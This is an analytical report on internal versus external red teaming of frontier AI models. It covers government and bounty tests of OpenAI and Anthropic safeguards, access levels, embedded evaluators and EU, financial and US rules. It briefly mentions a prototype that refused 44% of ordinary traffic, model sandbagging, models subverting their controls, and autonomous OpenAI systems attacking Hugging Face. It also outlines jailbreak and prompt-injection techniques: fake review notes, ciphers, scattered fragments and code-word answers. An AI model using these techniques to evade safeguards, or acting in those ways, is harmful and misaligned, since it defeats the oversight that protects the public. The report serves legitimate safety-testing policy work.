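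Outsiders found useful things in these cases, but OpenAI's own staff might have found them too. A company could hire its own biologist, but it would struggle to employ a specialist in every language, profession and regional dispute that its users might bring to a chatbot, and few companies would need most of those specialists for more than a week.

Developers often add external testers' findings to their internal tests. After testers found gaps in how DALL-E 3 handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write more prompts like theirs for selected topics. A classifier then checked whether the system refused each prompt or rewrote it safely. This turns a few weeks of human testing into a static test set that can be rerun with little human work.

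### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

The clearest case of outsiders finding something that earlier testers missed involves ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. It can browse the web, run code and open a user's files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that several cybersecurity organisations tested it for prompt injection alongside an internal team.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI studied an early version and later attacked the released product. CAISI found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless because other security measures blocked their use. Its testers then got past those measures by adding a prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites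 where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

A team that only attacked the model or only looked for software bugs would have missed this. CAISI had people who could do both, and they also used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the flaws.

From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past OpenAI's defences against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it versions of the model with some safeguards removed, unreleased prototypes, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the private reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. The institute could also have individual defences switched off, and OpenAI disabled account bans during the tests. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute attacked again after each set of repairs.

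The table shows what four groups of external testers found in ChatGPT agent and the early versions of its defences. FAR.AI is an AI safety research organisation.

| Testers | Effort | Findings | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced red teamers with relevant PhDs | 16 people | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's threshold for biological risk | OpenAI patched each one or decided that its policy allowed the content |
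| FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | three attacks that beat some layers of defence but not all | none described |
| UK AI Security Institute | four rounds | seven universal attacks | OpenAI patched all seven |
| CAISI | continued after release | two software flaws, usable with a prompt injection | OpenAI fixed both within one business day |

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, the institute had sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others described mistakes in how OpenAI had configured the product that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and that retraining the model would not have fixed.

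Towards the end, the institute needed sophisticated methods to find a new universal attack, and its attempts set off many moderation flags. OpenAI expects account monitoring would catch a real attacker who did this. That seems likely for someone using one account. But the institute's testers had no reason to hide, and a careful attacker could spread the work across many accounts.

OpenAI tested its monitoring separately, using two days of traffic from its red teamers. Every active tester ended up in the queue for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. This was a useful check that a fixed list of prompts couldn't have provided. But people who send dangerous requests all day are probably easier to spot than a patient attacker.

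Both institutes also tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers had access to unprotected and partly protected models, design details, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores.

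In early versions, the testers could get material past the filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They also disguised requests with ciphers, or split harmful phrases into pieces and scattered them through a longer text. They built a program that improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal. Anthropic could patch some of these weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak encoded the conversation so effectively that Anthropic restructured its defences instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flaws or the hours spent, so it's hard to compare this work with its other tests.

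### Bounties and public challenges

Anthropic's bounty schemes provide much better numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that organises such schemes. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants knew in outline how the defence worked. They had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

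The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242–7,417). They submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000. No report had answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report had answers to more than five.

That result looks very strong, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unfit to sell. Many of the better attacks exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, while others produced very long answers that earned points because they included so much material.

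One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a bug that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker can exploit a flaw in any part of the product.

Anthropic then improved the system and tested it automatically on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% against the model without classifiers, and the new version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the unprotected model. In a related test, no single technique got answers to all ten questions, which suggested that the new version could also withstand universal jailbreaks.

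In February 2025, Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 conversations, spending about 3,700 hours. To succeed, they had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants did, all in the last two days. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

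Participants in the challenge had some advantages that real attackers would lack. An automated grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have studied the suspicious accounts and repaired the classifiers. Still, the week of public attacks revealed a universal jailbreak, which the automated tests had given little reason to expect.

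*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four later rounds. A high-risk flaw is counted when a single attack gets at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions. The table's last column counts attacks that got that much detail on all eight.

| Defence | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
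| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap first filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

A combined filter replaced the separate ones in response to attacks that hid a request in scattered pieces or disguised the answer in code words. An answer about "food flavourings" looks harmless unless the filter also processes the message that defined the term. The government testers had used similar methods. These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On difficult science questions, one disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%.

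The falling rates are encouraging but less conclusive than they look. If the final version had been as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between rounds. The low count isn't simply due to a lack of effort, since testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final round.

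In the third row, bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red teamers working outside the scheme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty is therefore not proof that a system is safe. The result also fits Anthropic's earlier suggestion that bounties produce many varied reports while specialist teams find the subtler flaws.

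Other developers run similar schemes. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened on the day ChatGPT agent came out and asked for one prompt that would get answers to ten biological and chemical questions. Unlike a single company's bounty, a competition that covers several developers' models can compare them, because the same players attack every model in the same scenarios. In the contest of late 2025, attacks succeeded about seventeen times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest.

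### Who tests the newest models?

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Recent cards from Anthropic combine the company's own attacks with external benchmarks. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. The card for Mythos 5.1 describes that model as Anthropic's most robust to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

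Results on such benchmarks have improved very quickly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, says that Gray Swan tested the model with the UK AI Security Institute in 19 scenarios. Single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the success rate stayed near zero with 100 attempts.

The June card also covers adaptive attacks on coding agents. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised the card, reports a success rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for the previous model, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt and every scenario is equally hard, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so the true figure is probably lower.

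OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published their own adaptive tests of recent models, using GPT-Red and the agent swarms described earlier. Much of the detailed public evidence about how well the strongest models withstand adaptive attacks therefore comes from the companies that built them. This is likely because few outsiders could afford to train something like GPT-Red or get access to a leading model without its safety classifiers.

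An external benchmark only partly makes up for this. It lets readers compare models on scenarios the developer didn't choose, but a benchmark that reuses old attacks is only a static test set.

### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose an internal team finds 50 flaws in a prototype and the developer repairs them all. An outside team then spends a month on the finished product and finds three. The outsiders may still be the better testers, because only the flaws the internal team missed were left. If the outsiders had gone first, they might have found 40 easy flaws.

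External testers sometimes start before the developer has finished its own testing. The UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's defences while they were still prototypes, so OpenAI might later have found some of the institute's seven universal attacks itself. Ahmad and colleagues point out that findings from early testing can become obsolete if the developer changes the system. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but by then the public is using it.

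Access can matter even more than timing. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, while the UK institute found seven in four rounds. But the institute attacked a different company's system, could read the monitor's reasoning and didn't have to worry about bans, so we can infer very little about either group's skill from these results. Skilled people also move between teams. Milad Nasr worked on the Gemini tests and later led *The Attacker Moves Second*, while Christopher Choquette-Choo worked on Gemini and then on OpenAI's GPT-Red.

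Developers also publish much more about what outsiders found than about what their own teams found. OpenAI's account of the Atlas attacker does not include a count of flaws, and OpenAI left the details of its prompt-injection tests out of the ChatGPT agent system card to avoid helping attackers. Counts of findings are also hard to compare, because one universal jailbreak may get a model to answer questions on every dangerous topic, while one of the 179 submissions might be a single debatable answer.

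None of these programmes compares internal and external testers on equal terms. The closest comparison comes from the two-filter system, which bounty hunters failed to break universally but other experts broke. Those experts had automated tools and may have had more time. Cunningham and colleagues don't say who employed the experts, so the result is better evidence for the value of expertise and tools than for choosing either internal or external testers.

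A fair test would give an internal and an external team the same unrepaired version, access, budget and grader, and keep them from sharing results. The overlap between their findings would then be more useful than either total. If the internal team finds $a$ flaws, the external team finds $b$ and both find the same $m$, a standard method from wildlife surveys estimates the total number of flaws as

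$$N = \frac{ab}{m}$$

If the internal team finds 20 flaws, the external team finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimate is 30 flaws in total, of which the teams have found 25. If only three are the same, the estimate is 100, of which they have found 32. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice, teams tend to find the same easy flaws and read the same papers, so the true total is probably higher.

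## How independent are testers the developer selects and pays?

Testers from outside a company can still depend on it. The company may choose them, pay them, decide what they test, limit what they see and control what they publish. Each of these kinds of control biases results in a different way, and removing one leaves the others in place.

A developer that chooses its testers can avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it, without asking anyone to soften a finding. It can also turn a tester away. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. This shows that such testing still needed the developer's consent, though it doesn't show that the model was unsafe.

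Payment matters even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the tester's next contract might. Testers who refuse fees can still depend on developers in other ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, says on its website that AI companies have given it model access and free usage, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An organisation in that position could lose these benefits if it fell out with a developer.

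Developers also tend to set the scope of testing. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. But testers assigned many topics may have little time to look for risks that nobody at the company thought of. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Testers who only check the developer's claims may miss problems that those claims don't cover.

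Limited access usually favours the developer, because a tester who can't reach a flaw and a tester who searched thoroughly and found none will both report no flaw. A developer that controls publication can also mislead readers even when every published report is accurate. If ten teams test a product, three find serious flaws and the developer blocks those three reports, the public sees only seven clean reports.

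### The EU's conditions

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets conditions on several of these points. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies that build the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories.

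Under that chapter, an independent external evaluator does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and the developer does not control the evaluator's conclusions. Evaluators must have adequate access, information and time. For testing after release, access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which shows what an attacker could get from it if the safeguards failed. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

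Developers are not allowed to analyse the evaluators' test inputs without permission. A developer that read them during a test could block each successful prompt as it arrived, so the result would partly measure how fast its staff react. It could also train the next model on those prompts, which would make the results of a repeat test look better than they should.

In testing after release, the developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. That gives it about six weeks to fix a flaw, but it can't block publication altogether.

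The definition is stricter than ordinary commercial practice. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer would not meet it, however skilled and honest its staff. A nonprofit that takes no fee but relies on free access is harder to classify. The developer still selects the evaluators, and people could disagree widely about what "adequate" means.

### What testers can conclude from each level of access

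Ahmad and colleagues classify access by how finished the system is.

| What the testers attack | What they can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | early signs of new abilities and risks | hard to use, and unlike the product the public will get |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | whether defences inside the model, such as refusal training, work | says little about the safety of the finished product |
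| Unreleased model with its outer defences | whether filters and similar defences work | may lack account bans and other enforcement |
| Released product | how all the defences work together | the public is already using it |

A jailbreak of an unprotected prototype isn't evidence that the finished product is unsafe, and a test of the finished product reveals little about what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

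*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also considers how far testers can see into the model, what the company tells them and how long they have. It is about testing for dangerous abilities, but the same limits affect red teaming. It proposes three access levels, each adding to the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | What a tester can conclude |
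|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box, including versions without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and a way to switch filters off | protective prompt, how the safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | at least 20 business days | whether there are obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | grey-box: token probabilities, filter responses, and the ability to train the model further | settings used in the product, detailed methods of internal tests | at least 20 business days | where the safeguards are weak, and a better estimate of the model's most dangerous abilities |
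| AL3 | white-box: the model's internal activity, gradients, and full access to the filters | full internal reports, contents of the training data, filter thresholds | more than 20 business days | whether the model hides abilities, and whether the company's own results hold up |

Higher levels of access mostly help testers interpret failed attacks. For example, if a request gets no answer, a tester who can see the filter's response knows whether the filter or the model stopped it. If only the filter did, the next step is to disguise the request. White-box access could also help testers detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

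In practice, testers have often had less than AL1. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside organisations had under a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With so little time, testers mostly have to use existing tools, so a test meant to be adaptive can end up generic. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days for testing, or white-box access to a model whose weights were not public.

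More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. A tester with complete documentation but only black-box access may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. A tester given a thousand pages of internal reports and one week to review them won't read most of them. Charnock and colleagues believe that developers could offer AL2 now without serious security risks.

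### Testers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Even with longer access to a finished model, testers would miss some failures. In 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine through a chat window. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded testing itself, but the argument is sound.

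Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's criteria for independence resemble the EU's. For example, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

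OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and covers four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe those two organisations' agreements. The table compares these agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

| Testers | What they examine | Limits on publication |
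|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
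| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

All three testers can tell the public about the redactions. METR can also say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. The other two can explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

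Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the most detail about its terms. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the equipment. OpenAI approves individual staff members and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access during the pilot. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce therefore controls its conclusions but has much less control over the evidence it can use.

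*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for the other two, METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and its agreed access. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may be very useful, but Goodfire has the weakest claim of the four to be an independent check.

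Most of this work examines whether models misbehave on their own. Only part of it is red teaming, and little of that concerns jailbreaks by the public. The terms still matter to red teams, which need the same kinds of access and would face the same limits on publication.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers.

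METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is far better than undisclosed editing, because readers know where evidence is missing. But they can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusions, so they have to trust METR's judgement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is easier to check because the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

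### Are these testers a real check?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR also lacks the legal powers of the supervisors that regulators place in banks, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to them.

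The point about legal powers is stronger. AI safety testing is a small field, and a rule against friendships would exclude many of the people who know how to do it. Developers could manage personal conflicts of interest by disclosing them and assigning different staff, but neither measure would stop a developer from ending an inconvenient assessment.

OpenAI's scheme has drawn criticism for falling short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve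 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

These rules could matter a lot, because employees often know which defence they had to rush or which warning a manager ignored. Employees are also unlikely to raise complaints through a process that alerts the company. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

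Confidentiality agreements create a similar problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI seems to have behaved well here, but other companies may not, especially if the findings are much worse.

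The prospect of repeat business can make testers less independent even without such a clause. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, and Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI several times before. Working repeatedly with the same developer makes testers faster and better informed, but also gives them more to lose from a dispute. A developer could reduce this pressure by committing to several assessments in advance, or by letting someone else choose the next tester.

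Another complaint is that red teaming can become "security theater", a show of caution that does little to improve safety. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) made this argument after finding that the term covered activities with very different purposes, methods and reporting rules. An announcement that "external experts tested the model" is theater if nobody can find out what the experts attacked, for how long, or whether the company fixed anything afterwards.

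Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature for a different reason. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no clear standard to apply. Cotra wants the evidence to be public because researchers can't develop good standards from the private judgements of a few evaluators. This is a serious objection to the November report, since even a fully independent tester could misinterpret the redacted evidence.

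Security is a good reason for some secrecy, though. Attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with access to filters learn how to get past them, and that firms working for several developers might accidentally pass technical knowledge from one developer to another. Attackers also target testers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

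These dangers mostly justify controls on how testers work. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, have testers read sensitive documents on site, close their accounts after an agreed period and log what they open. It can also ask for time to repair a flaw before testers publish the details. It can do all this without the power to block an unfavourable conclusion, and the security argument is much weaker when a company uses it to protect its commercial lead.

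A company can also make its internal testers more independent of the people who build its products. The red team could have its own budget and report to a committee of the board, so the manager responsible for a launch can't edit its findings or cut its funding. The team would still work for the company and share many of its assumptions. But a protected internal team with full access may produce more reliable results than outsiders who have one week and a contract that restricts what they can publish.

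### Protection for testers nobody invited

A researcher who attacks a public chatbot without an invitation avoids several of these conflicts. The developer doesn't choose or pay her, and it can't tell her what to test. But she usually has only black-box access, and her work looks much like abuse, so the developer may close her account or take legal action because she broke its terms of service.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who loses her account during testing. Developers' own access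 programmes are a poor substitute, since the developer decides who gets in.

The main difficulty is telling researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers either let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet applicants, or offer a fair way to appeal a suspension. Neither would remove all legal risk from testing. A developer can give up its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor, or a customer whose private data the researcher exposed, from taking legal action.

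The EU's Code contains a narrower protection. Developers that sign it agree not to retaliate, legally or by technical means, against independent external evaluators who test a released model and publish what they find. The evaluators, in turn, must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. However, the developer sets the criteria for accepting evaluators, so the protection may not cover someone who finds a jailbreak on their own.

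## When should testing be internal, external or both?

Any organisation that runs an AI system should do some of the testing itself, if only to check that its fixes work. Deciding whether and when to bring in external testers as well is harder. The table lists the factors that matter most.

| Factor | Favours internal testers | Favours external testers |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | an early prototype | a version close to release, or already released |
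| Secrecy | testers would need trade secrets or private data | the hazard itself is secret, and only government specialists can handle it |
| Expertise in-house | staff can design attacks and judge the results | nobody on staff has attacked an AI system or knows the subject |
| Severity of failure | embarrassment or a small refund | injury, a large data breach or mass casualties |
| Speed of change | a new version every week | a few big releases a year |
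| Cost | frequent repeat tests | skills needed for only a few weeks |
| Who needs convincing | the team that builds the product | regulators, customers or the public |

These factors often conflict. For example, a model's trade secrets favour internal testers, but if the model could help someone build a weapon, the danger to the public favours external ones. Severity and audience should usually decide whether outsiders take part, because internal work won't satisfy a regulator who doesn't trust the company. The other factors mostly affect when outsiders start and how much they see. A company worried about its secrets can have outsiders work on its premises, and one whose prototype changes every day can wait to bring them in until the design settles.

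A rough calculation helps with cost. An outside test is worth buying if

$$pL > C$$

where $C$ is the full cost of the test and $L$ is the loss from a serious failure. The probability $p$ is the chance that the test leads to the repair of a flaw that would otherwise have caused that loss. Suppose a test costs $40,000. If the worst plausible failure would cost $20,000, the test can't pay for itself. If it would cost $4 million, the test is worth buying whenever $p$ is above 1%. Nobody knows $p$ precisely, but a buyer may only need to judge whether it is closer to 0.1% or 10%.

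A company whose product injures someone may lose much less than the victim does, so it will spend too little on testing if it counts only its own costs. This is a good argument for legal rules about who does the testing.

### Advice from OpenAI and Japan

Ahmad and colleagues name three considerations in choosing between internal and external testers at OpenAI: timing, subject expertise and intellectual property. They have found external testers particularly valuable when a product does something new, such as running code or editing part of an image. No reliable benchmark exists at that point, and nobody has enough experience to know what a good one would measure. The list omits severity and cost, which matter more to a company with less money than OpenAI.

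The Japan AI Safety Institute writes for a wider range of companies. It wants the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for the product, even if they work for the same company. If a company has too few people who can plan and carry out attacks, the institute suggests that the company's security specialists work with a third party.

The institute considers subject experts, such as doctors and pharmacists for a healthcare product, crucial where a successful attack would seriously damage the business or where the system must meet high safety standards. It recommends bringing them in from outside if the company has nobody suitable. A team may well need subject experts as well as experts in attacks, since it takes a pharmacist to judge whether a medical chatbot's forbidden answer would hurt anyone.

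The institute wants senior management to oversee the exercise, but it leaves the product's manager to set the budget and hire the third party. This is a weakness because that manager has the most to lose from a bad result. Having an executive outside the product team choose the testers and sign the contract would be a simple improvement.

### What the EU's Code requires

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree both to evaluate their most advanced models themselves and to have independent external evaluators do so. The evaluations must include attacks on the safeguards, such as jailbreaks, to the extent that the developer relies on those safeguards to call a risk acceptable.

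There are two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it knows well. The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the safety chapter came out. The developer then has to establish three things about the new model:

- It foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
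- The model scores no higher than the reference model on simple, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- No known difference in design, abilities or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

This exception makes sense for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. However, capability benchmarks don't measure how well a model resists attack, and a less capable model may be easier to jailbreak. The condition about safeguards covers only known differences, while red teams are meant to find unknown ones. A reference model that qualifies by its age may never have had an outside test.

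The other exception is for a developer that can't find qualified evaluators. Evaluators need expertise in the hazard, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect any trade secrets they see. The developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it still appoints nobody, it can continue without an outside evaluation, but it must consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

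Very few people specialize in some hazards, so an exception like this is probably necessary. But the developer writes the call for applicants and sets the pay, so it could cause a shortage by making an unattractive offer. The Code also doesn't specify how much weight to give the extra uncertainty.

The Code calls for independent outside reviews of the security of a developer's own computers only where internal expertise is inadequate. This is close to the Japanese advice on staffing. The stricter rule for dangerous models seems meant to secure outsiders' independence as well as their skills.

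### How EU financial firms test their defences

Financial regulators have more detailed rules on the same question. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial firms to run threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack a firm's live computer systems while imitating the attackers most likely to target it. The law is a useful precedent for dividing work between staff and outsiders, although it covers computer systems in general rather than AI specifically.

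Supervisors decide which firms must do these tests, based on each firm's importance to the financial system and exposure to attack. Article 26 requires a test at least every three years, though a supervisor can ask for a different frequency. Firms continue ordinary security testing in between, and critical systems need it at least once a year, according to *DORA*, guidance from the Austrian regulator FMA.

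Banks that EU law classes as significant must always use external testers. Other firms can use their own staff, but every third test must be external. A firm that tests only once every three years, the minimum frequency, could therefore go nine years between external tests.

Article 27 sets extra conditions for internal testers. The supervisor has to approve their use, check that the firm has enough resources and make sure that it avoids conflicts of interest. The firm must also hire an outside company to study who might attack it and how. DORA, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, allows internal testers so that companies can use resources they already have.

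*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* requires an internal team to have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the past 12 months. A team that mixes staff and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't meet the requirement for an external test by adding one consultant. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks. The staff who defend the systems don't learn about the test until it is over, because they would otherwise be more alert than usual.

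Some of these ideas would work well for AI. A developer could pay an outsider for a few days to describe its likely attackers, then have its own staff carry out the attacks. This would cost much less than a full external test and reduce the risk that the internal team tests only for threats it already had in mind. The developer could also keep a test secret from the staff who monitor accounts, to find out whether they notice it.

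The third idea is the "leg-up", in which the firm gives testers who get stuck the information or access they need to reach the next stage of the attack. For example, an AI developer could switch off a filter after a week of failed attempts, so that the testers still have time for the other defences.

The supervisor also has much more control than under the AI Code. It approves the scope of the test, can reject the firm's choice of testers and takes part in every phase. If a financial firm can't find fully qualified testers, it may, in exceptional circumstances, hire less qualified ones and take steps to reduce the added risk. An AI developer in the same position may go without an outside evaluation. The financial rule seems better because an imperfect outside test usually provides more information than none.

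The three-year interval is far too long for AI, since developers now replace their leading models several times a year.

### What US law requires

California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI models, but neither law, as enacted, requires developers to hire outside testers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by disclosing that. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar disclosure-based approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

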